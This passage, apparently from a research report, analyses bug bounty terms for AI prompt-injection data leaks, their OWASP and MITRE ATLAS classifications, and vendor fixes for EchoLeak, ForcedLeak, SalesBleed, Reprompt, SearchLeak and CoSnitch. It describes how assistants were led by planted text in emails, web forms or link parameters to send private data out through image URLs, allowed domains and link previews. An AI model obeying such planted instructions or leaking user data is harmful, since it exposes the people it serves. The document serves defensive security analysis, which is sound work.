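| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A researcher qualifies for VIP with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. In the public program, researchers without a good enough record on HackerOne can submit only a limited number of reports, up to four at first. The new terms apply to reports submitted from July 27, 2026.

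On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source program, which covers software whose code Google publishes, such as the programming language Go (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid," and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Researchers can still use Google's other programs where their findings fit.

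Google's pause has little direct effect on prompt-injection leaks, because the AI program covers Gemini and Gmail. It could affect a leak in one of Google's open-source AI tools if no other program covers that tool.

At GitHub the connection is closer, but AI-written reports don't explain everything. GitHub's post about the flood also discusses prompt injection, which GitHub places under "shared responsibility" when users choose to give an AI tool the hostile content. GitHub says such reports are often well written and technically accurate but misunderstand where the security boundary lies. It would presumably object to a report written entirely by hand for the same reason.

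GitHub's reasoning is fair when someone downloads an unknown project and asks an assistant to analyse it. It doesn't apply to a leak like EchoLeak, because the victim never chose the attacker's email and Copilot retrieved it without being asked.

The May 2026 version of GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* already ruled out payment for reports that only showed text influencing Copilot's output. An injection could qualify if it exposed data across repositories or customers, gave the attacker extra privileges, or caused unauthorised actions without the required confirmation. GitHub has since added exclusions for its coding agent and for the server that connects outside AI tools to GitHub. A report that a stranger's GitHub issue can steer the agent within its assigned repository earns nothing. The finder has to show the agent reaching another repository, or a secret or network resource outside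 the assigned one.

GitHub also refers flaws in Copilot Chat for Visual Studio Code to Microsoft, which maintains that extension. Tenable's filename attack would therefore fall under Microsoft's rules.

The submission limits may still discourage people who look for prompt injections. A model's output can vary between runs, so an attack can work for the finder and fail for the reviewer, which gives a newcomer with only four submissions a reason to report something more predictable. GitHub hasn't published figures that would show whether this has happened.

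### One leak under each vendor's rules

Suppose an assistant reads a stranger's text during ordinary work and sends the stranger private data without the user clicking anything. The attack works eight times in ten on default settings. The finder is the first to report it, and the report is complete. The text arrives by email in most of the products below, through a web form in Copilot Studio and Agentforce, and in an issue on GitHub.

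The differences in reward don't follow the amount of harm. GitHub pays a VIP researcher at least three times as much as a newcomer for the same leak. A researcher reporting a leak to Salesforce or Anthropic would have to submit the report to learn how much it would earn.

| Product | Does the leak qualify? | Award | What could prevent or reduce payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Yes, if the platform is at fault | $30,000 as inference manipulation | Microsoft blames the customer's design, or chooses a $12,000 category |
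| Google's Gemini in Gmail | Yes, as sensitive data exfiltration | Up to $15,000, plus any bonus | Google already lists the leak as a known issue |
| Microsoft Copilot, consumer version | Yes | $12,000 as information disclosure | Microsoft treats it as inference manipulation, at $8,000 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Yes, if Microsoft rates it Critical | No published amount | Microsoft gives it a lower severity |
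| GitHub Copilot coding agent | Yes, if the agent reaches outside its assigned repository | $5,000 if High or $10,000 if Critical; for VIPs, $20,000 or at least $30,000 | The data never leaves the agent's repository |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | Yes, because it works more than half the time | Up to $7,500 | The report recommends no fix |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Unclear | No announced price; largest award for any flaw is $60,000 | The finder has no invitation, or Salesforce blames the configuration |
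| Anthropic's Claude | Unclear | No established price for such a leak | Anthropic places it outside its threat model |

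## Where do these leaks fall in the OWASP and MITRE ATLAS lists?

Reports on prompt-injection leaks often carry codes such as LLM01, from OWASP's ranking of risks for developers who build applications on language models, and AML.T0051, from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques attackers use against AI systems. Neither organisation uses its list to decide whether a particular product is vulnerable, so a leak can match entries in both lists even if the vendor has closed the report.

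### OWASP's two lists

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its main list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, on August 3. The guide gives developers, system architects and security teams attack scenarios and ways to reduce the risks. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection ranks first, sensitive information disclosure second, excessive agency third and improper output handling last.

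Those four matter most for leaks. Sensitive information disclosure means an application reveals data it should keep private. Excessive agency means the AI has more access, tools or independence than its job needs. Improper output handling means other software uses what the model writes without checking it, as when a browser loads an image from an address the model supplied.

OWASP numbers the risks by rank, so the same code can refer to different risks in different editions. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition kept all ten categories but changed the rank of eight.

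| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | LLM06 | LLM02 | LLM02 |
| Excessive agency | LLM08 | LLM06 | LLM03 |
| Improper output handling ("insecure" in 2023) | LLM02 | LLM05 | LLM10 |

The code LLM06 has stood for three different risks, so it is only useful when given with its year. In the 2026 list it means unbounded consumption, the runaway use of computing resources. Reddy and Gujral used the 2023 numbers in their analysis of EchoLeak, although the 2025 edition was already out. Anyone who looked up their LLM06 in the 2026 list would mistake the data leak for an attack on computing resources.

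OWASP also renamed its "system prompt leakage" category "hidden context exposure", which according to Real Python covers any context that users aren't meant to see but an attacker can read back. The new name would better fit the internal documents that El Yadini got out of a support assistant by asking for raw JSON.

The ranking is partly a matter of opinion. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP analysed 7,714 incidents for this edition, the first time it had used such data, but still based the list mainly on a community vote. The vote and the data disagreed in places, and Invicti's headline says that the top risk "almost didn't make it". One possible reason is that people who record incidents tend to note the stolen data and may never learn that an injected instruction caused the theft. Researchers also find many of these leaks before criminals do, so there is no incident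 to count.

In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, for AI systems that plan and act with little supervision. Its codes run from ASI01 to ASI10. Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026) identifies ASI01 as agent goal hijack and ASI02 as tool misuse. A goal hijack occurs when an attacker's text changes the agent's goal, and tool misuse occurs when the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way.

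### How ATLAS describes an attack

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) divides attacks into tactics and techniques but doesn't rank them. A tactic is the attacker's aim at a given stage, such as exfiltration. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, such as getting a chat window to load an image with stolen data in its address. Each technique has a code beginning AML.T and a maturity grade of feasible, demonstrated or realized.

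In the July 2026 version of ATLAS, MITRE grades indirect prompt injection and theft through a rendered image as "demonstrated", and exfiltration through an agent's tools as "realized". In 2025, for example, somebody published a fake connector for the email service Postmark that secretly copied the attacker on every message users' agents sent. That attack used malicious software and needed no prompt injection.

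ATLAS also contains case studies, in which MITRE breaks an attack into numbered steps, assigns a technique to each step, and labels the case an incident or an exercise. MITRE added EchoLeak as case study AML.CS0059 on June 30, 2026, more than a year after its disclosure, and labels it an exercise because Aim's researchers carried it out.

### EchoLeak, entry by entry

The table follows the chain from the attacker's email to the attacker's server. MITRE's case study uses AML.T0051.002 for the third step and AML.T0025 for the last. The other matches are based on the names and definitions in the three lists.

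| What happens | OWASP LLM list (2026) | OWASP agentic list | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider emails instructions to an employee | LLM01 Prompt injection | ASI01 Agent goal hijack | AML.T0093 Prompt infiltration via public-facing application |
| The email covers many topics, so that Copilot will retrieve it | LLM09 Vector and embedding weaknesses | ASI06 Memory and context poisoning, arguably | AML.T0066 Retrieval content crafting; AML.T0070 RAG poisoning |
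| An employee's question brings the email into the prompt, and the model obeys it | LLM01 Prompt injection | ASI01 Agent goal hijack | AML.T0051.002 Triggered prompt injection |
| The model picks out the most sensitive item it can see | LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure; LLM03 Excessive agency | ASI01 Agent goal hijack | AML.T0057 LLM data leakage; AML.T0085.000 RAG databases |
| The answer includes an image whose address contains the data | LLM10 Improper output handling | No close match | AML.T0077 LLM response rendering |
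| A Teams service forwards the request to the attacker | No close match | No close match | AML.T0025, theft by conventional network means |

The EchoLeak injection fits two MITRE ATLAS codes. AML.T0051.001, indirect injection, covers instructions in material the model takes in from elsewhere, such as a database or website. AML.T0051.002, triggered injection, covers instructions that sit in the victim's environment until a user or an event activates them. MITRE classified EchoLeak as triggered injection, so a search of the ATLAS case studies for indirect injection alone will miss it. MITRE added the triggered injection code only in November 2025, so early analysts of the attack could not have used it.

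MITRE classified the Teams service under a technique unrelated to language models. It also applies that technique to a malicious software package that sent stolen files out in DNS queries, the lookups computers make to find websites. This fits the view that the last part of EchoLeak was an ordinary web flaw.

Tool misuse (ASI02) is a weak match for EchoLeak. Copilot searched the employee's files, which a reviewer could count as using a tool, but it had no tool for sending data, and the browser and the Teams service moved the data instead. ShareLeak and PipeLeak are much clearer matches because in both, the agent itself emailed customer records to the attacker. They fit ASI02 and AML.T0086, exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation, whose definition gives sending emails as an example.

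Excessive agency also fits those two leaks better than it fits EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral apply it to Copilot pulling an outsider's email into an internal conversation. This is defensible if "agency" includes what a system may read, though Copilot's only action that the employee hadn't requested was writing a bad answer.

### What each label tells a developer to repair

A developer who classifies EchoLeak as prompt injection will probably start by filtering hostile text from the input or marking it as untrusted. Microsoft already had such a filter, and Aim's wording got past it.

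If a leak is classed as sensitive information disclosure, the natural fix is to limit which data the model can see alongside untrusted text. Reddy and Gujral suggest sorting sources by how much the company trusts them and answering each question from a single trust level. Copilot would use internal sources by default and read outside emails only if the user asked it to, so it would sometimes miss a relevant email from a customer.

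If the flaw is classed as improper output handling, the fix is to the link filter. Microsoft could make it recognise every way of writing a link or image, and allow only addresses that cannot forward a request. Excessive agency instead calls for limiting the agent's permissions. In EchoLeak there was little to remove except read access, but in ShareLeak the customer or Microsoft could have stopped the agent from emailing unknown addresses.

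The 2026 OWASP list puts improper output handling last, although a complete output filter would have stopped EchoLeak. The order reflects risk across all applications built on language models, so it is a poor guide to which part of a single attack chain to fix first.

Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences in a grid that shows which parts of the attack each should stop. In the grid, strict rules on which sites the chat page can contact stop the theft but don't keep the model from following the attacker's instructions. Labelling outside text keeps the model from following them but doesn't stop the theft. Only human approval is marked as stopping both. The grid deserves caution because they call it theoretical and ran no experiments, yet its key refers to "our tests". It also marks the restriction to internal sources as failing against zero-click theft, while their text argues that EchoLeak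 "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The text is more convincing, since an email that never enters the prompt can't affect the answer.

### One incident, many labels

Analysts have placed EchoLeak in quite different categories. The security vendors Fidelis Security and NeuralTrust both use it as their example of agent goal hijack. Fidelis Security quotes OWASP's explanation that an agent "cannot reliably distinguish legitimate instructions from attacker-controlled content." This describes the weakness well, although Copilot was closer to a search tool than an independent agent.

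Servtep's *M365 Copilot Zero-Click Prompt Injection (EchoLeak)*, a page from a personal project, uses T1190, "Exploit Public-Facing Application". This code comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional systems. Only employees could question Copilot, so the public-facing application was the company's email. The ATLAS technique AML.T0093 describes this more precisely, because its definition lists email among the public-facing applications through which an attacker can plant text for an AI to read later.

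The mapping by the network-security vendor Aviatrix is harder to defend. It includes a malicious link that the user opens, but the finished EchoLeak attack needed no click. It also includes the poisoning of an agent's memory, but nothing in the published accounts involves Copilot's long-term memory. Aviatrix lists the flaw as "exploited in the wild", whereas MITRE found no evidence of exploitation. A security team that imported this entry would look for the wrong signs in its logs.

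Some mappings differ because analysts are classifying different ranges of attacks. Cohesity, a data protection vendor, maps prompt injection in general to AML.T0051, AML.T0093 and AML.T0061. AML.T0061 covers prompts that make a model copy them into its output, so that they spread to other AI systems. EchoLeak's email did not spread, but Cohesity's advisory also covers other attacks.

Finders sometimes invent their own labels. Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, describes that leak as a "Parameter-to-Prompt Injection", in which part of a web address becomes part of the prompt, combined with two classic web bugs. ATLAS has no exact equivalent among its types of injection. Its direct type covers attackers who use the model themselves, and its indirect type covers material that the model takes in from a separate source. But in SearchLeak, the victim clicked a link that submitted the attacker's prompt.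 The two web bugs fall largely outside the LLM list, as the Teams flaw does.

### Does either list include scope violation?

Aim's term "LLM scope violation" has no equivalent in either OWASP list. Prompt injection is broader, since it doesn't have to involve private data. Sensitive information disclosure covers the result but can happen without an attacker. Agent goal hijack concerns the agent's goal, whether or not the agent touches private data. Describing EchoLeak as a scope violation takes at least two entries, one for the untrusted text and one for the data it reached.

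In ATLAS, the closest technique is AML.T0057, LLM data leakage. It covers prompts that make a model reveal sensitive information, including information from sources connected to the model. The definition doesn't depend on where the prompt came from, so it would cover an employee who prompted an assistant to reveal a colleague's salary as well as an outsider who sent the prompt in an email. MITRE summarises EchoLeak without using Aim's term.

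Reddy and Gujral don't include scope violation when they map the attack to OWASP's categories, but they give it its own column when they compare defences. They need the column to distinguish between defences that keep outside text away from private data and those that only stop the data from leaving.

The lists also lack an entry for the combination that makes these leaks possible, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* likewise treats EchoLeak as a combination instead of a single flaw. ATLAS comes closer than OWASP to recording one, because its case studies link each step to the next. Readers can see that removing one step would have stopped the attack, which they can't see from a set of separate OWASP codes.

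### Other assistant leaks in ATLAS

EchoLeak has several relatives among the case studies. All of them are exercises by researchers.

| Case study | Where the instructions were | How the data left |
|---|---|---|
| AML.CS0029, Google Bard, 2023 | A shared Google document | An image address on a Google-owned domain |
| AML.CS0035, Slack AI, 2024 | A post in a public channel | A link that the victim had to click |
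| AML.CS0037, Copilot Studio, 2025 | An email to a customer-service agent | The agent's own email tool |
| AML.CS0063, Google Gemini, 2025 | A calendar invitation | A web address opened in the browser |
| AML.CS0066, ChatGPT, 2025 | An email in a connected inbox | A series of prepared web addresses |

An important part of EchoLeak had appeared more than a year earlier in the Bard case. Google allowed the chat page to load content only from certain domains, but anyone could host a script on one of them. The researcher put a script there and had Bard send it the user's conversation inside an image address. EchoLeak used a comparable gap in Microsoft's list of allowed domains.

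In the ChatGPT case, called ZombieAgent, OpenAI had already stopped the assistant from building or altering web addresses, so that it could not add stolen data to one. Researchers at the security company Radware instead gave it a ready-made address for each character, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening the addresses in order. In ATLAS terms, the researchers kept the same tactic and changed only the details of the technique.

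Inclusion in ATLAS doesn't depend on the vendor's verdict. In case study AML.CS0036, researchers at Lumia Security took login tokens from the memory of the Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT desktop apps and could then read the victim's conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational, and Microsoft replied that the attack didn't bypass a security boundary that would justify a CVE. MITRE recorded these responses and published the case anyway. ATLAS also lists an attack from August 2024 in which an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot give an employee the attacker's bank details for a payment, although Microsoft's current bug bar would probably treat this as a content issue.

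This openness suits a catalogue of attacker behaviour, because defenders need to know which methods work, regardless of who is to blame. It also means a vendor's critics can't cite an ATLAS entry as proof that a product is defective.

### How people use the labels

These classifications are most clearly useful in preparing for attacks. Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas* (2026) combines incidents and research cases with MITRE mappings, recommended monitoring, and response plans, including one for suspected data theft through Copilot or another language model. A shared technique code helps because two leaks with different names may leave similar traces. A team that learned to look for odd image requests after EchoLeak can apply the same search to any attack under AML.T0077.

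Testers can use the codes in a similar way. Cohesity links its three ATLAS techniques to advice based partly on its own tests of companies' AI systems. The case studies are more useful than the codes alone. For example, someone checking an assistant's list of allowed domains could follow the Bard case and look for a domain where strangers can host a script. OWASP's categories are better for finding large gaps in a test plan, such as trying many injections but never examining what happens to the output.

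There is less evidence about procurement. In September, OWASP (2026) announced an expanded directory of AI security products and new sponsors that sell such products. Its main list had been downloaded more than 10,000 times within 48 hours. The downloads show interest but not how many buyers put the categories into contracts, and the praise in the announcement comes largely from vendors. One of them, Michael Bargury of Zenity, advises companies to start with excessive agency, the category on which expert opinion and the incident data agreed most clearly. Zenity has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells security for AI agents, but the advice also fits ShareLeak and PipeLeak.

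A buyer could use the labels to ask a vendor which steps of AML.CS0059 its product would stop, and whether it would still stop them if the filter missed the email. This is more useful than asking whether the product protects against LLM01, because any vendor with a filter could say yes to that.

Regulators might reach these labels through cross-references. OWASP offers a guide that connects its advice to established security, risk and compliance frameworks, but its announcement names no law or regulator that requires the categories. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* places the agentic list within a voluntary AI governance framework for the financial industry.

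Reddy and Gujral come closer to binding rules by matching each part of EchoLeak to NIST's catalogue of security controls. US federal agencies must apply these controls, which also underlie FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud services. For example, they match Copilot's use of an outsider's email to least privilege, and the Teams request to control of information flows. An auditor can require a cloud provider to show that such a control works. An OWASP code creates no similar duty, so its legal force would come from the control matched to it.

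Microsoft, Google, GitHub and OpenAI use their own categories and conditions for triage and payment. None of their published award rules ties a payment to an OWASP or ATLAS entry, though a finder can add the codes to help other researchers compare leaks.

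## Do these choices lead vendors to fix the cause?

A vendor that closes one exfiltration channel gets nearly all the official credit it would get for fixing the root cause. The finder's attack stops working, any CVE record describes a fixed flaw, and the vendor can close the case. This could steer researchers and vendors away from the root cause. Five leaks at Salesforce and Microsoft show that vendors do leave root causes in place, but they are weaker evidence that bounties and CVE rules are why.

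### How the incentives might work

Bounty teams pay for working leaks, so a researcher who already knows that an assistant follows instructions in untrusted text can earn an award most quickly by finding another way to get data out. The award tables at Microsoft, Google and OpenAI list no award for showing that several leaks share a cause.

Bounties probably affect where researchers look much more than what vendors build. Suppose a redesign that keeps outside text away from private data would cost a company $5 million in engineering time. The company could pay for 166 leaks at $30,000 each, Microsoft's highest standard award for steering a model, before the redesign became cheaper.

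Excluding known problems may discourage researchers from reporting the shared cause or any channels that remain open. PromptArmor published the Antigravity leak it found without first reporting it to Google, because Google had already acknowledged the risk.

Missing CVE records can make a repeated flaw look like an isolated one. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* list 13 CVE identifiers in July and August 2025 for Tableau Server, which customers install themselves, but the entries up to early October don't mention ForcedLeak, the Agentforce leak that became public in September. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) reports that a later Agentforce leak, SalesBleed, has no CVE identifier either.

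Specialists noticed the repetition despite the missing records. Zenity traced image-based data theft through three attacks: one on Microsoft's Bing assistant in June 2023, then EchoLeak, then ForcedLeak. Aim Security, which found EchoLeak, called ForcedLeak a variant of it (The Hacker News, 2025). Customers are less likely to read every finder's blog, so the missing records matter more to them.

The last incentive comes from how vendors close reports. An engineer can test whether a demonstrated leak still works and close the report when it doesn't. Engineers have no comparable test to show that an assistant has stopped following strangers' instructions, so a report about that problem could stay open for years.

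### Salesforce: two leaks through one form

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature copies entries from a public web form into a company's customer database as sales leads. In ForcedLeak, which Noma Security reported on July 28, 2025, the attacker typed instructions into such a form. The instructions took effect only when an employee asked Agentforce about the lead.

In *ForcedLeak*, Willison reports that the planted text was a short list of questions. One was about mixing colours, which has nothing to do with sales. Another asked for the leads' email addresses, and the last instruction told the agent to put them in an image's URL. Salesforce allowed its pages to load images only from listed domains, but one of those domains had expired, so anyone who registered it could receive the data.

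Salesforce acknowledged the report within three days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce secured the expired domain again and began enforcing a control called Trusted URLs. This control removes any web address that isn't on an approved list from the agent's answer before the employee sees it. Paganini (2025), in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, dates the start of enforcement to September 8.

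Securing the domain stopped leaks to one address. Trusted URLs was a much broader limit on where data could be sent, covering every unapproved address in the agent's answers. But the agent still read entries from the public form and could treat them as instructions.

Zenity reported SalesBleed on June 1, 2026, less than nine months after that repair. The attacker again typed instructions into a Web-to-Lead form and waited for an employee to ask Agentforce about the lead. Antipov (2026) reports in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that the Trusted URLs filter mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences, so an image address containing stolen data could get past it. Agentforce could tell the employee that security policy had blocked the content although the request had already been sent.

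Poireault calls the theft DNS-based, while Antipov says the browser requests an image from the attacker's server. These accounts are compatible because a browser normally has to look up a domain before it can load an image from it.

Zenity found a second way to leak data, through Slack. Slack automatically opens links to create previews, so posting a link with data in its address was enough to send the data. A third flaw let Agentforce post in Slack discussions without asking the employee or clearly showing who had started the action. An outsider could use this flaw to send phishing messages that seemed to come from a company's own agent.

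The agent could read customer accounts as well as leads, and Zenity stole company names, deal sizes and email addresses in its demonstration. The malicious lead stayed in the database, so the agent might follow its instructions again whenever someone asked about it.

Salesforce fixed the filter on August 18, according to Poireault. Antipov reports that Zenity confirmed this fix the next day, confirmed on August 20 that Slack messages were labelled correctly, and confirmed by September 21 that the whole chain was fixed. Risky Slack actions now require the user's confirmation by default.

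As 三村 points out, Trusted URLs was one layer of defence and was never meant to prevent prompt injection. SalesBleed shows that the ForcedLeak repair left the entry point open, so a mistake in the filter was enough to make customer data reachable again. It doesn't show that the repair was useless.

### Microsoft: three leaks through a link

A link to Copilot can carry a prompt in the address's q parameter. In Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026), such a prompt made personal Copilot send the victim's data to the attacker's server by opening an address that contained the data. The server replied with further instructions, so nobody could tell from the original link what the attacker would steal.

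Reprompt's entry point was a parameter that, as Varonis notes, Tenable had already described in ChatGPT and LayerX had described in Perplexity. Microsoft received the Reprompt report on August 31, 2025 and patched the flaw on January 13, 2026.

SearchLeak, which Varonis disclosed in June 2026, used the q parameter in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace product. Taler writes that the researchers were surprised the technique still worked there, because Microsoft was supposed to have added more guardrails for business customers. Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, quotes Varonis' research director describing SearchLeak as an extension of the first technique.

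The rest of SearchLeak depended on two web flaws. Copilot turned any web code in its answers into harmless text, but only after it had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the attacker's image before the safeguard took effect. Microsoft's policy blocked images from unknown domains but allowed Bing. Bing's image search would fetch any address it received, including one that pointed to the attacker's server and contained the stolen data.

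In EchoLeak, data had left the same product in much the same way, through an image and a Teams service that fetched addresses. A year after EchoLeak was disclosed, researchers found another Microsoft service on the allowed list that also fetched addresses. This is the clearest repetition in either company's history, because finding such services is conventional security work that requires no progress on language models.

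The third leak, CoSnitch, affected personal Copilot again. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports that the researchers kept asking Copilot why a prompt in a link couldn't run automatically. In one explanation, Copilot mentioned an undocumented parameter that made the prompt run automatically when combined with q. Copilot could then search connected services such as Gmail and send what it found to the attacker by opening a web address, as in Reprompt.

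Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, so Microsoft knew about the attack when it patched Reprompt in January 2026. The two attacks have nearly the same entry point and the same way of sending data out. Microsoft didn't fix CoSnitch until August 18, 2026.

Microsoft may have changed the entry point. In Varonis' account of Reprompt, q runs a prompt by itself, but in its account of CoSnitch, q only fills in the text box and the user still has to press Enter. Requiring that step would be a sensible design change, though the undocumented parameter bypassed it. Because the dates overlap, it is impossible to tell whether the Reprompt patch was responsible for any change.

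| Leak | Entry point | Way out | Days to repair | What the vendor changed | What recurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Web-to-Lead form | Image on an expired trusted domain | 42 | Secured the domain and enforced Trusted URLs | EchoLeak's use of an image and an allowed domain |
| SalesBleed | Web-to-Lead form | Image that evaded Trusted URLs; Slack link preview | 78 for the filter, 112 for the whole chain | Corrected the filter; labelled Slack posts and required confirmation | ForcedLeak's form and use of an image |
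| Reprompt | Link to personal Copilot | Copilot opens the attacker's address | 135 | Not described by Varonis | An entry point known from ChatGPT and Perplexity |
| SearchLeak | Link to Microsoft 365 Copilot | Image fetched through Bing | Report date unknown | Fixed it on its own servers; details unknown | Reprompt's entry point and EchoLeak's kind of exit |
| CoSnitch | Link to personal Copilot with an extra parameter | Copilot opens the attacker's address | 230 to 260 | Fixed it on its own servers; details unknown | Reprompt's entry point and exit |

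The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* overstates the case by describing EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak as "three disclosures in six months", each of which got past the previous fix. The disclosures span a year. Reprompt affected a different product from the other two, and Microsoft may never have applied its fix to the workplace version, so SearchLeak didn't necessarily get past that fix.

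Salesforce fixed its leaks faster than Microsoft did, even though Microsoft publishes more about its bounties and issues more CVE identifiers for such leaks. The four repair times give no evidence that openness speeds up repairs, but there are too few of them, from only two companies, to show that it slows repairs down.

### Could the vendors have fixed the cause?

Vendors have a good excuse for not fixing the cause, since nobody knows how to make a language model ignore every instruction in the text it reads. Even a company with perfect incentives would have to keep closing the channels through which data leaks while researchers worked on the problem.

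This explanation doesn't account for the web flaws in these attacks, which also recurred. Microsoft twice allowed images from a service that would forward requests. Its safeguard against Reprompt covered only the first of two requests, and the one against SearchLeak started after the browser had loaded the image. Salesforce's filter misread web addresses. Engineers know how to prevent all these mistakes, so vendors could have looked for related flaws more thoroughly after each report.

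Incomplete repairs are also common in ordinary software. In *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023), Google's Maddie Stone counted 41 previously unknown flaws that attackers were found to have exploited in 2022, and classified 17 of them as variants of flaws already reported. Many were in browsers and operating systems with established bounties and routine CVE records. This makes it harder to blame the repeated Copilot leaks on rules that treat AI flaws badly, and fits a broader explanation, that vendors fix the example they receive but not the underlying cause.

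A root-cause fix also doesn't require a perfect model. Salesforce could process public leads with an agent that has no access to customer accounts and can't display web addresses. An attacker could still control that agent but would have little to steal. The product would be less useful, because an employee couldn't ask it whether a new lead already belonged to an existing customer.

Poireault reports that Zenity sees the same danger in any agent with three abilities that closely match Willison's "lethal trifecta". Companies buy agents largely for this combination, so sales give vendors a stronger reason to keep the design than a bounty gives them to change it.

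### What channel fixes prevent

Closing a channel is worthwhile even if the cause remains. PromptArmor explains that several attacks on Agentforce depend on the agent's answer containing the attacker's web address. Salesforce can stop all attacks that rely on this, including undiscovered ones, by removing unapproved addresses.

Blocking one address protects much less than blocking a whole type of channel. If Microsoft removed only Bing's image search from its allowed list, an attacker could still try every other service on the list. If Microsoft also blocked all images in answers based on private data, the attacker would have to find a way to send data out without images. Both changes are channel fixes, but blocking the images would have stopped both EchoLeak and SearchLeak.

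Channel fixes may also work better against criminals than against researchers. A criminal who copies a published attack will fail once the vendor has closed that route, while a skilled research team may spend months looking for another. Varonis had seen no exploitation of CoSnitch, and Microsoft said it had no evidence of malicious use of SearchLeak, according to The Next Web. These statements are only partly reassuring, because both attacks sent data through requests that looked like normal Copilot activity.

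Nobody has published a count of the attacks that Trusted URLs stopped between September 2025 and SalesBleed, so its benefit is hard to measure.

### The cases that become public

The five leaks are not a random sample of vendors' repairs, because researchers usually write about attacks that work. If Microsoft had redesigned part of Copilot and made ten attacks impossible, the researchers who tried them and failed would probably have published nothing.

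All three leaks through links were also found by Varonis. After Reprompt worked, Varonis's researchers had an obvious reason to try the same entry point in other products, and they later described a one-click leak in Atlassian's assistant too. The attacks are similar partly because of what this team chose to test. Varonis, Zenity and Noma sell security products and benefit from publicity, so they might have done the same research without any bounty.

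This selection makes it impossible to estimate how often repairs fail. It matters less for the narrower claim that some repairs left related routes open. SalesBleed alone shows this for Web-to-Lead, and the dates of the CoSnitch report and the Reprompt patch show it for personal Copilot. Simonovich's three attack chains on Microsoft 365 Copilot suggest that the problem continues.

### Changes that went beyond a channel

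In July 2025, Microsoft described a broader approach to its defences than its individual patches suggest. The approach combines measures that make injection less likely, tools that detect it, and limits on the damage if it succeeds. The limits include blocking known exfiltration channels, asking users to approve certain actions and restricting which data Copilot can access. Microsoft presents these as layers because it expects some injections to get past the first ones.

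The account also discusses FIDES, a Microsoft research system that comes closer to a root-cause fix. FIDES labels each piece of data by how trustworthy and confidential it is, and tracks the labels as an agent works. If text from a stranger has influenced the agent, the system can block an action that would send out private data, whatever instructions the text contained. FIDES doesn't have to recognise an attack to block it, but the labels must be correct, and the system can also stop legitimate work that mixes outside and internal information.

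SearchLeak became public almost a year after Microsoft published this account. A system that enforced such labels on Copilot's answers should have stopped it, since the attacker's link was untrusted and the mailbox was private. Either Microsoft hadn't applied this kind of protection to Enterprise Search, or it treated the text in the link as the user's own request. The second would be a serious gap in the labels, because a person who clicks a link may not have written or read the prompt inside it.

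Salesforce changed Agentforce's design in August 2025, while it was still working on ForcedLeak. On August 14, it announced that a person would have to confirm two actions that change customers' contact details. On August 25, it added eight more actions, including cancelling an order and resetting a password. Salesforce called these measures proactive and did not link them to ForcedLeak, but the timing makes a connection plausible.

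Requiring confirmation limits what an injected instruction can do, whichever form or email it came from. But it would not have stopped ForcedLeak, in which the agent only wrote an answer and the browser loaded an image. Confirmation also slows users down, and Salesforce warned that its service agents would ask for approval more often.

Salesforce wrote that it was applying the measure to all of Agentforce's standard actions. Later leaks suggest the coverage was incomplete. PipeLeak, published in April 2026, sent data by email with no confirmation required, and SalesBleed used a standard Slack action that also required none. Salesforce was improving a general control, but it added confirmation to these two actions only after researchers had demonstrated attacks.

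These are real design changes, but none of them stopped Agentforce from reading a stranger's form entry in the same context as customer data.

### Evidence from ordinary software

Research on older kinds of software gives some evidence that outside pressure speeds up repairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) studied vulnerabilities handled by CERT, a US centre that coordinates disclosure, and others listed by the website SecurityFocus. Public disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws.

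Similarly, work on a fix for OpenAI's conversation logs began only after PromptArmor had published the leak. The five leaks at Salesforce and Microsoft don't show whether publication leads to fixes, because the finders waited for repairs before publishing. The prospect of publication may still have influenced the vendors.

The finding on disclosure partly applies to hosted assistants, because a vendor that cares about its reputation has the same reason to act quickly after bad publicity. Hosted services may benefit even more, since their fixes reach every customer at once.

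But the study measured how soon vendors released patches, not whether the patches removed the cause. A vendor under pressure can usually block an image address faster than it can redesign an agent. Publicity could therefore lead to more and faster channel fixes without changing the number of root-cause fixes.

Research on bounties has a similar limit. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined the programs for Chrome and Firefox. Outside researchers in these programs found roughly a quarter of the vulnerabilities fixed in released versions of the browsers, at a cost that compared well with hiring security staff. This is good evidence that bounties help companies find flaws, but it doesn't show that vendors who pay them build safer designs.

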